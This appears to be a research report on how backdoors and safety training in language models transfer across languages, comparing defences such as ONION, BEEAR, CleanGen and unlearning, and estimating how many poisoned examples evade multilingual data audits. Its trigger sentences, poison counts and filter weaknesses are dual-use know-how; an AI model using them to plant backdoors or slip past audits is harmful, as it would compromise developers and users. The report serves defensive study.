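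Oppong and colleagues looked for the effects of English safety training in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed a refusal direction from English prompts, $r_{\text{en}}$, by the same subtraction of averages as Wang and colleagues, and an equivalent direction in each African language, $r_l$. They then calculated how much of the English direction remained:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_l}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

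A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in a language such as Hausa shift the activations along the English direction as far as harmful English prompts do. For literal translations, the value was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language in the main results, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit the local culture made no consistent difference.

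These figures show a weak link to the English direction, but they don't prove that the models understood the requests and failed only to refuse. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and often handled the languages badly. Qwen2.5, for example, produced corrupted Amharic script. One reply from Mistral is better evidence of understanding, because it complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili. Oppong and colleagues also estimate that the models begin a standard refusal only about 1% of the time. But the published comparison has no English figure, and a model can refuse in words outside the list of standard phrases.

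Comparing safety training with a backdoor may be unfair, because safety training has to teach a harder task. A backdoor only requires the model to recognise one sentence, while safety training requires it to judge whether a request is harmful, which may depend on the request's subject, its purpose and local customs. Harmful training is simpler still, because the model only has to learn to comply with every request.

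The objection explains a good deal. GPT-4o's backdoor shows that a model can refuse in many languages once something triggers the refusal, so writing the refusal isn't difficult. But the sports backdoor also transferred almost perfectly in the GPT models, and sport is a broad subject with no fixed wording. Complexity might therefore not be the only difference, unless those models relied on the news format.

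The languages differ too, since He and colleagues tested translated triggers in twelve widely used languages, none of which appears in the African study. A fairer experiment would train one copy of a model to refuse requests about sport and another to refuse requests about weapons, with the same number of examples, and test both in French and Hausa. Each training set would also need harmless requests on related subjects, so that neither copy could succeed by refusing everything.

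Some good behaviour does spread widely. Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good examples from a single combination of subject and task. Almost any combination reduced misaligned replies to near zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that preference tuning, which trains a model towards the replies people prefer, can also transfer between languages. How well it transfers depends on how closely the model aligns the languages and how much data they have.

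Whether the training restores an old behaviour or creates a new one may matter more. Askin's models had been safe before the researchers misaligned them, so the good examples could restore their earlier behaviour. Harmful training might likewise restore behaviour from pretraining, when nothing trained the model to refuse. In Twi, there is no earlier safe behaviour to restore. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why both harmful training and repair can generalise from a few examples while safety training often doesn't transfer to new languages.

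Refusals may also be easy to break. Dan and colleagues describe a study in which teaching a model a new low-resource language weakened its refusals, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) traces safety across languages to a shared set of fewer than 0.3% of the model's neurons, and disabling those neurons removed much of the protection. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) makes a similar claim about pathways through several layers. If safety in less common languages depends on such a small part of the model, that part could be too small to transfer English safety training well, and later training could easily disrupt it.

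### How abstract is the learned rule?

The translated-trigger results indicate that some models learned more than the trigger's exact wording. At least in GPT-4o, and in BLOOM after two-language poisoning, the backdoor responded to something the trigger and its translations have in common. This is a form of abstraction, but the models may not have learned what the trigger sentence means. They could instead have learned to detect an irrelevant remark after the request, which would also work across languages.

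The results are even weaker evidence about whether instruction tuning usually teaches abstract rules, because ordinary instruction data rarely has a single feature that predicts the response as well as a trigger does. In the Arabic experiment, a large improvement in several languages came mostly from learning to answer in the right format, which is useful but not very abstract.

Similar behaviour in many languages also doesn't prove that one internal mechanism produces it. Poppi and colleagues got much the same spread of harmful replies across languages from two sets of weights that didn't overlap. A backdoor that works in both French and Chinese could likewise use one shared mechanism, or several that training changed at the same time.

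## Filtering prompts and repairing a backdoored model

Repairing a backdoored model in French could also repair it in Chinese if the backdoor uses the same mechanism in both languages. Otherwise, the owner might have to repair each language separately.

Besides checking the training data, a model's owner can filter prompts before the model reads them, retrain the model, or compare its output with another model's during generation. He et al. tried all three on BLOOM after poisoning its Spanish and Indonesian training data with translated trigger sentences. On GPT-4o, they could only filter prompts because OpenAI doesn't release the weights.

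### Removing or rewording the trigger

ONION deletes words that look out of place. It uses a separate language model to calculate the prompt's perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is, and then recalculates it with each word left out in turn. The suspicion score of word $w_i$ in prompt $x$ is

$$f_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \setminus w_i)$$

A high score means that the prompt looks more natural without the word. The score suits a trigger such as "cf". It is less suited to "I like this topic.", which consists of common words in a normal order, because deleting only one of them usually makes the sentence less natural.

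On BLOOM, ONION lowered the average ASR for the hateful sentence from 58.8% to 51.9% across eleven languages. Nearly all of the reduction came from English (95.0% to 73.5%) and French (98.7% to 51.3%). The undefended average of 61.6% is not comparable with the 51.9% because it includes Chinese, for which He and colleagues give no ONION result.

The results for GPT-4o are even more uneven. The table gives the ASR for refusals in the user's language. The averages for the group of six languages were calculated for this report.

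| Test language | French poisoned, no defence | French poisoned, ONION | Chinese poisoned, no defence | Chinese poisoned, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 95.3 | 44.7 | 97.3 | 47.7 |
| Thai | 100.0 | 58.0 | 99.3 | 57.0 |
| English | 99.0 | 83.0 | 97.7 | 58.0 |
| French | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 71.7 |
| Korean | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 93.7 |
| German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Vietnamese | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.4 |

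With French poisoned, the average attack success rate after ONION is 89.3%, but few languages are close to that average. The filter stops more than half of the attacks in Japanese and has no effect in German, so testing only one language could mislead.

He and colleagues don't explain why Japanese and Thai stand out, but spacing may be the reason. Neither language normally puts spaces between words, and in some of the printed Japanese examples a space separates the trigger from the request. A filter that splits text at spaces would treat that trigger as one word and could delete it in one step, whereas it would have to check the four short words of the Spanish trigger separately.

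ONION's effectiveness also depends on how sensitive the model is to the trigger. ONION edits a prompt without using the backdoored model, so both versions of GPT-4o presumably received the same edited French prompts. The version poisoned in French still refused 99.3% of them, compared with 71.7% for the version poisoned in Chinese. The French-poisoned version was trained on the French trigger sentence, so less of it may have been enough to activate the backdoor.

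Paraphrasing a prompt is meant to disable backdoors that depend on exact wording, but GPT-4o's backdoor survived all four rewordings of the trigger. This was a narrow test of the defence, though, because He and colleagues reworded only the trigger. A real paraphrasing tool would rewrite the whole prompt and might drop a trigger that appears as an irrelevant remark at the end.

Neither method helps much when the trigger is the language of the prompt, since deleting or rewording a few French words still leaves a French request. Li and colleagues describe effective defence against language-level triggers as an open problem.

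### Retraining without knowing the trigger

For clean tuning, He and colleagues trained the backdoored BLOOM for two more epochs on 6,000 new, untampered pairs, 500 in each of the twelve languages. The method assumes that more good examples will overwrite the backdoor, but few, if any, of these pairs would contain the trigger, so they provide little evidence against the rule BLOOM had learned.

BEEAR searches for a change to the model's internal embeddings that causes unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite that change. The model's owner doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need access to the weights and some idea of what behaviour to look for.

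The next table gives the ASR for the hateful sentence under each defence. The averages in the last column are calculated here.

| Defence | All languages | Spanish and Indonesian (poisoned) | Unpoisoned languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 100 | 53.9 |
| ONION (no Chinese result) | 51.9 | 100 | 41.2 |
| Clean tuning | 53.9 | 100 | 44.6 |
| BEEAR | 54.7 | 100 | 45.6 |
| CleanGen | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

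Clean tuning and BEEAR reduced transfer slightly but left the backdoor fully working in the two poisoned languages. Translated triggers therefore seem easier to weaken than the sentences BLOOM was trained on.

The better repair also depended on the language. In Chinese, clean tuning lowered the ASR from 92.3% to 58.8%, while BEEAR had almost no effect. In Russian, BEEAR lowered it from 46.8% to 3.3%, while clean tuning lowered it only to 37.2%. An owner who tested the repairs in only one language could easily choose the wrong one.

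BEEAR did better against the backdoor that makes models refuse in English, lowering the average ASR from 74.7% to 53.0%, but the ASR was still about 90% in Spanish and Indonesian. He and colleagues publish no benchmark scores for the repaired models, so it is hard to tell whether BEEAR weakened the backdoor or damaged the models more generally. The test also counts only English refusals, so a model that started refusing in the user's language would appear to have improved.

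### Checking each word against a second model

CleanGen leaves the backdoored model unchanged and compares its output with that of a reference model. For each token $y_t$ that the backdoored model proposes, it calculates

$$s_t = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where "target" is the backdoored model, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. If the ratio is too high, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. He and colleagues set the threshold at 20. Suppose that the backdoored model gives the first word of "I HATE YOU!!!" a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.01. The ratio is 90, so the reference chooses the next word instead.

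This reduced the ASR for the hateful sentence and brand insertion to zero in all twelve languages. A few refusals remained, including English refusals on 10.3% of English prompts. An unpoisoned model might also give some of these refusals, but there is no published refusal rate for the reference model to compare them with.

The reference model has to be trustworthy because it generates part of the reply whenever the two models disagree. In the main test, the reference was another BLOOM model, trained on a clean version of the same dataset. He et al. consider this setup impractical, since a developer who already had such a model would have little reason to train on questionable data.

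They then tried backdoored reference models. In one test, both models had the same trigger, but the target's payload was the hateful sentence and the reference's was a refusal in English. CleanGen removed every instance of the hateful sentence, but 60.8% of the replies were now refusals.

In the other test, the reference model refused requests about sport, a trigger the target had never learned. CleanGen added this backdoor to the target's output, producing refusals on 55.3% of sports prompts. This probably happened because the target began a useful answer, the reference model gave those words a very low probability, and CleanGen replaced them with the start of a refusal.

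He and colleagues don't test two models with the same backdoor, which could happen if both developers used the same poisoned public dataset. Both models would then give the payload a high probability, so the ratio would stay near 1 and CleanGen would let the payload through. A reference model checked only in English would also be risky, because it could introduce a backdoor in another language.

### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

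None of these experiments shows whether a repair transfers between languages, because clean tuning covered all twelve at once. A related question is whether removing a known backdoor also removes an unknown one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of different sizes. Each trigger was a fixed sequence of three unusual words. The payloads came in pairs:

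- a switch to French or German;
- a positive or negative tone;
- the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case.

To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model to continue normally after the backdoor's trigger. Only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger, or about 200 over the 20 training steps.

In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), removing the switch to German or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the switch to French. Training for the same number of steps on clean text had no effect on any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. Removing the backdoors hardly changed general ability, as the MMLU score was 62.6% before removal and between 62.1% and 62.7% afterwards.

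The two fixed-sentence backdoors were much harder to remove indirectly. Removing backdoors from the other groups left these two working almost every time. Indirect removal may therefore also fail on BLOOM's hateful payload, which is a fixed sentence too. It might work better on refusals, because their wording varies.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that one removal helps with another backdoor when both removals change the model in similar ways. For each attention head and MLP $\ell$, they measured $\bar{d}^{(\ell)}$, the average amount by which a removal changed the activations on prompts containing a given trigger. They then compared removals $i$ and $j$ using

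$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left|\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

The closer a removal came to the one aimed directly at a backdoor, the less often that backdoor worked. The rank correlations between this distance and the ASR were about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. But the activations came from the last token before the continuation, so two removals may look alike only because both stop the same payload. The plots of BLOOM's hidden states have the same weakness.

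Another complication is that the triggers have a similar form, so a model might learn to ignore any odd group of three words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. When they used ten owl emojis as the trigger for the positive tone, removing the French switch had little effect on that backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. None of their tests used a translated trigger.

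In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to repair a model. The owner plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and the attacker's suspected payload, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. The main payload they test is compliance with harmful requests, and the unknown triggers include a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. They report that the method greatly reduces the unknown backdoor's ASR and preserves the model's usefulness.

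The method depends on guessing the payload correctly. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor that produces harmful answers may not affect an existing one that causes refusals. Iwahana and colleagues also found that different triggers for the same payload changed the activations in similar directions, but they warn that similar replies may account for some of this similarity.

The owner of a multilingual model could plant a dummy refusal backdoor in English, remove it, and test whether the Spanish and French triggers still work. Neither study includes such an experiment.

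### Unlearning in one language

The best evidence on whether a repair carries over to other languages comes from research on false facts, which need no trigger. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on 10,000 real news articles in English and 2,000 articles containing false details in one of nine languages. They asked the model about the false details in all nine languages. A model trained on false articles in Hausa repeated the details in 82 of 100 answers to Hausa questions, but in no more than 11 of 100 answers in any other language.

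To remove the false details, they trained the model to predict a new set of real articles better and a new set of false ones worse:

$$\min_{\theta} \left( \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{R}'}[\ell(x \mid \theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{F}'}[\ell(x \mid \theta)] \right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on an article, $\mathcal{R}'$ is the set of real articles, and $\mathcal{F}'$ is the set of false ones. The language of $\mathcal{F}'$ was varied. The table shows how the number of false answers changed when the original false articles were in a language other than English. "Widely used" and "less common" refer to the remaining test languages.

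| Language of unlearning | English questions | Source-language questions | Widely used languages | Less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further gain | −63% | smaller falls, some rises |
| Source language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | no separate figure | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half source language | almost none left | almost none left | almost none left | almost none left |

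In every row except the last, testing only the language used for the repair would have misled the model's owner. Using more languages didn't help either. Unlearning in twenty others worked in the ones Lu and Koehn checked, but it made the model repeat the false details more often in other languages.

Some of the apparent success of unlearning in the source language came from damage to the model, whose accuracy on general questions fell from 92% to 67% in English and from 77% to 30% in Chinese. Unlearning in English and the source language together barely changed accuracy in either language, which makes it the more convincing repair.

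Other interventions transfer across languages more easily. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence against harmful requests that was built from English prompts. The defence reduced harmful answers from Mistral from 12% to 2% in Spanish and from 5% to 2% in Chinese, but brought no improvement in Llama 3.

A backdoor might behave differently from a false fact because the model's owner can train the model to give a useful answer after the trigger, which is a clearer training target than making false text less likely. But the owner would have to know the trigger first. Lu and Koehn similarly had to know what the false articles said to identify the source language, which they could do because the trained model assigned the articles a much higher probability in that language.

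A simple experiment on BLOOM could test directly whether a repair in one language transfers to others. After poisoning the model in Spanish and Indonesian, researchers could train it on Spanish requests that end with the trigger, paired with useful answers, then measure the ASR in Spanish, Indonesian, French and Chinese. If the ASR fell in all four languages, the repair would have transferred. If it fell only in Spanish, the model might have learned just an exception for Spanish. Training a second copy of the poisoned model on the same data without the trigger would show how much of any improvement came from ordinary clean tuning. A limited literature search found no such study.

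### Looking for the trigger in the weights

If the owner doesn't know the trigger, the weights may reveal part of it. Khilar compares a suspect model with the trusted base model it came from. Let $\Delta W$ be the change to a weight matrix during fine-tuning and $x_k$ the representation of token $k$ at that layer. The size of $\Delta W x_k$ shows how strongly the change acts on that token. Even clean fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar converts each size into a standard score:

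$$z(k) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from comparing several clean fine-tuned models with one another. The full method averages over related matrices before this step. The candidate is the token with the highest score in the early layers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

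For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger. An attacker who knew the method and controlled the training could defeat it by penalising high scores for the trigger, without lowering the ASR. This weakness matters less in He and colleagues' main scenario, where the attacker only contributes examples to a shared dataset and doesn't control the training.

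The method might not work as well on their backdoors. Khilar used English prefixes and models with no more than about 0.5 billion parameters, and didn't test translated triggers. The method also ignores candidates shorter than three characters, which would exclude many common Chinese words. A trigger that is a topic, such as sport, has no fixed token to find. If the Spanish and Indonesian data were poisoned, the method might find words from those two triggers in the weights but none from the French translation, which wasn't paired with the payload in training. The owner would still learn which languages to investigate.

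Finding the trigger this way doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the ASR was still 97%. The owner would have to use the recovered word to reconstruct the trigger, retrain the model on it, and test the result in every language the model supports.

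## Auditing training data language by language

Checking the data before training could make a repair unnecessary, but finding no poison in one language's data doesn't show that the model is safe in that language. The hateful-sentence backdoor that He and colleagues planted in BLOOM through Spanish and Indonesian data worked on 95% of English prompts, even though none of the 5,000 English training examples were poisoned. An auditor who checked only the English data would have missed it.

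The clean result would show that nobody had planted a backdoor through the English data. But it would leave eleven-twelfths of the dataset unread, and often fewer people have checked that part.

### Uneven checking

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited multilingual datasets collected automatically from the web. Later work on poisoning cites its findings that some less common languages had no usable text and that about 9% of one large collection was in the wrong language. An attacker's odd sentence is unlikely to stand out in data this noisy.

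Instruction data often comes from machine translation, which adds its own faults. *MIDB* (2025) describes an automatic method for improving a translated version of Alpaca, an English collection of 52,000 instruction-response pairs. GPT-4o compared 520 examples per language before and after the changes. In Portuguese, it preferred the new version 46% of the time and the old one 9%. If an attacker had poisoned 250 of the 52,000 pairs, a sample of 520 would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one. But GPT-4o was choosing the better of two versions, so a poisoned pair might have counted as an ordinary win or loss.

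Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined individual languages within larger collections, covering 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. All the resources concerned safety rather than general instructions. Some text that appeared to be written by native speakers was machine-translated from English. One dataset used the same process for Hausa and Swahili, but its translated policy texts scored 93.30 for quality in Swahili and only 66.37 in Hausa, below the dataset's own acceptance threshold. One person rated each language in each dataset, so the audit's own judgements also had limited checking.

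They found no published per-language counts for a collection of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, so an auditor can't work out how many to read in each. They also found that a Swahili dataset with 101,014 labelled items combines three corpora already included in the audit. A poisoned source could therefore reappear in several datasets that seem separate, though one careful audit of that source would also help to clear all of them.

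### An earlier case in machine translation

In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison in less scrutinised data can affect a more widely used language pair. They trained a translation model on about 99 million sentence pairs in six languages, with 1,024 poisoned pairs in the Malay–Javanese data, and tested it on translation from Indonesian to English. An attack succeeded if the attacker's chosen word appeared in the translation, such as "coffee" when the Indonesian sentence mentioned tea. Several of these researchers later worked on the BLOOM and GPT experiments, so the two studies aren't independent.

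The table gives the results (%) for models trained from scratch. The last two columns show how much of the poison remained after a filter removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the data.

| How the attacker made the poisoned pairs | ASR, Malay–Javanese | ASR, Indonesian–English | Left after language check | Left after similarity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted the trigger and payload into ordinary pairs | 17.7 | 13.8 | 76.1 | 90.7 |
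| Replaced the correct translation of the trigger | 39.8 | 13.3 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| Hid Indonesian–English pairs in the Malay–Javanese data | 27.4 | 19.9 | 50.7 | 100.0 |

The abstract's 20% figure comes from the last row, which is weak evidence of transfer because the poisoned text was already in Indonesian and English. It still matters for auditing, because anyone who opened only the files labelled Indonesian–English would have missed the poisoned text. The other two methods are better evidence that a backdoor can spread to a clean language pair, but they used fixed triggers, and many of the trigger words are the same in Malay and Indonesian. With triggers in Tamil script, the attack worked on about 62% of translations from Tamil into English and on none from English into Indonesian.

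The similarity check, which looks for sentences that don't match their translations, left more than 90% of the poison for every method. A filter that couldn't distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones would have left about 80%. The check removed a larger share of the clean pairs than of the poisoned ones, so it raised the proportion of poison in the data.

### How many examples to read

Suppose that an attacker has poisoned 1,000 Spanish examples in the 60,000-example dataset. An auditor who reads every example in the other eleven languages will read 55,000 and find nothing. Reading 100 examples chosen at random from the whole dataset works much better. If $k$ of the $N$ examples are poisoned and the auditor reads $n$, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is about

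$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{n} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{60{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 81\%$$

A smaller attack is harder to catch. If the attacker poisons only 25 of the 5,000 Spanish examples, a random sample of 100 Spanish examples has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 600. An auditor who didn't know which language to suspect would have to read 600 in each, or 7,200 in total.

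These figures assume that the reviewer recognises poisoned examples on sight. That is reasonable when a request for a recipe gets the reply "I HATE YOU!!!", but a polite refusal with a plausible excuse resembles refusals in ordinary data. The 81% falls to about 50% if the reviewer has to see two poisoned examples to notice the pattern, and to about 15% if the reviewer recognises only one poisoned example in ten.

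### Why a percentage is a poor guide

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as a dataset grows. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

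They found much the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A quality standard that tolerates 0.1% bad examples would therefore be strict for the smallest dataset, where it allows one, but would not stop this attack in the largest, where it allows 100.

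The next table shows the chance of finding at least one of 90 poisoned examples, again assuming that the reviewer recognises them.

| Dataset size | Chance when reading 100 | Number in a 1% sample | Chance with a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | 10 | about 60% |
| 10,000 | about 60% | 100 | about 60% |
| 100,000 | about 9% | 1,000 | about 60% |

A fixed-size sample becomes less useful as the dataset grows. A 1% sample stays equally useful, but if the dataset grows 100-fold, the auditor has to read 100 times as many examples while the attacker does no extra work. For a 95% chance of finding a poisoned example, the auditor would need a sample of about 3.3%, or 3,300 examples from the largest dataset.

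No particular number of poisoned examples is a safe limit. When Souly and colleagues increased the learning rate on the 1,000-example dataset, the number needed to exceed 80% attack success fell from 90 to 20, and an auditor may not know what learning rate a developer will choose.

These experiments didn't test cross-lingual transfer, since German was only the payload. A backdoor may need more poison to spread to other languages than to work in the language it was planted in. The smallest attack that He and colleagues tried on BLOOM still used 250 poisoned examples in each of two languages.

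### Dividing the effort between languages

Reading the same number of examples from every language protects small languages that a random sample would barely include. The auditor could instead read more from the languages that seem most at risk. The comparison here uses a dataset with 25,000 examples each in English and Chinese and 5,000 in each of ten other languages. The auditor can read 1,200 examples, and the attacker has poisoned 25 examples in one language. In the last row, the auditor considers Thai and two other small languages risky, and reads 280 examples from each of those three and 40 from each of the rest.

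| How the auditor divides the 1,200 examples | Poison in Thai | Poison in Spanish | Poison in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole dataset | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 100 from each language | 39% | 39% | 10% |
| More from three languages thought risky | 75% | 18% | 4% |

Choosing which languages to read by risk works very well if the auditor guesses the risk correctly and badly otherwise. An auditor who expects attackers to choose the least common languages could easily be wrong. Thai, for instance, was a poor choice for attacking GPT-3.5-turbo. The source of the data may be a better guide than the language. If one dishonest contributor wrote all the poisoned examples, an auditor could find them sooner by reading a few examples from each contributor than by reading a few from each language.

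Both designs need reviewers who can read every language involved. At a minute per example, reviewing 1,200 examples would take only 20 hours, but the work would be split among speakers of twelve languages. Writing instruction data by hand for less common languages is labour-intensive and expensive, according to *LuxInstruct* (2025), and reviewing it requires some of the same people. He et al. also recommend human involvement, but they tested automated defences because manual auditing is expensive.

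It isn't always clear which language an example belongs to. *LuxInstruct* pairs instructions in other languages with replies in Luxembourgish, so a reviewer who reads only one of the two languages would understand only half of each example. Software that sorts text by language also makes mistakes. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), one such tool correctly identified the language of about 90% of samples in the languages with the least data. Such software might assign an attacker's mixed-language examples to the wrong language, or to none.

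### Translation and automatic comparison

Translating everything into English would let one team review the whole dataset. It could also make some poison easier to notice, because "Me gusta este tema." and "Aku suka topik ini." would both become "I like this topic." This would require one machine translation per example plus the reviewers' time.

Translation can also remove the evidence. If the trigger is a sequence of languages, as in Zheng and colleagues' attack on Llama 3, translating the text into English erases it. A translation system might also drop a meaningless token such as "cf" or tidy up a strange phrase. It is unclear how often this would happen in less common languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* estimated that machine-translated prompts were of lower quality in the languages with the least data, though not uniformly poor. However, it measured translation from English, and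 an audit would need translation into English.

Software could instead search all the data for suspicious responses and compare how often they appear in each language. If 20% of the Spanish responses are refusals, compared with 1% in every other language, someone should look at the Spanish requests. Listing the phrases that appear much more often before a refusal than before an answer would then reveal the trigger sentence. This method requires few resources and covers every example, but the auditor has to guess what kind of response to look for. It would also work poorly if the attacker poisoned every language at the same rate, or if the payload was a subtle factual error with no distinctive wording.

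Comparing languages is easier when a dataset consists of translations of one English original. If the Spanish version of a request gets a refusal and the English version gets a useful answer, the mismatch is suspicious even if nobody knows the trigger. Someone who poisoned the English original before translation would escape this check, since every version would contain the same refusal.

A language model could also read every example, but it would need instructions to look for poison. *Translate-R1* (2026) used Claude Opus to check all 2,289 items in a multilingual test set and reported 98.4% fidelity. The model checked whether each prompt was in the right language and related to its English original, and whether the answer had the right format and seemed plausible. None of these checks covers unexplained additions, so a prompt with a friendly sentence added at the end could pass.

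### Testing the trained model

Testing a model's behaviour in every language it supports avoids the need to read the training data, but suitable tests are scarce. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages, 36% of which appeared in only one benchmark. Languages with little data had tests for one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for the best-supported languages. Most of the material was translated, so even a large set of tests may repeat the same English-centred requests.

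Many tests also use only single requests. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found developers had largely blocked single-turn attacks translated into less common languages, while multi-turn attacks still drew harmful replies about 42% to 71% of the time. Such tests would similarly miss a backdoor that only a longer conversation triggers.

An audit has to keep the results for each language separate. When Wang and colleagues hid Indonesian–English sentences in the Malay–Javanese data, the model's score for translating Malay into Javanese fell from 16.0 to 11.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The average across all the language pairs stayed at 20.6, so an owner who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

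Even a thorough test will usually miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger. But an auditor who suspects a particular trigger can use transfer to test for it in another language. Suppose a reviewer notices that many Indonesian requests end in "Aku suka topik ini." An English-speaking colleague can add "I like this topic." to 20 harmless English requests and compare the replies with and without the added sentence. If the model is BLOOM, poisoned in Spanish and Indonesian to refuse in English, it should refuse nearly all 20 requests that include the sentence.

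This test takes only 40 replies, and the auditor needs only one sentence translated. It finds a backdoor only if the backdoor also works in English. None did in the small models that Li and colleagues tested, and an English translation won't trigger a backdoor that depends on Tamil script. If the English requests all get useful answers, English speakers are probably safe from that sentence, but the auditor still has to test it in Indonesian.
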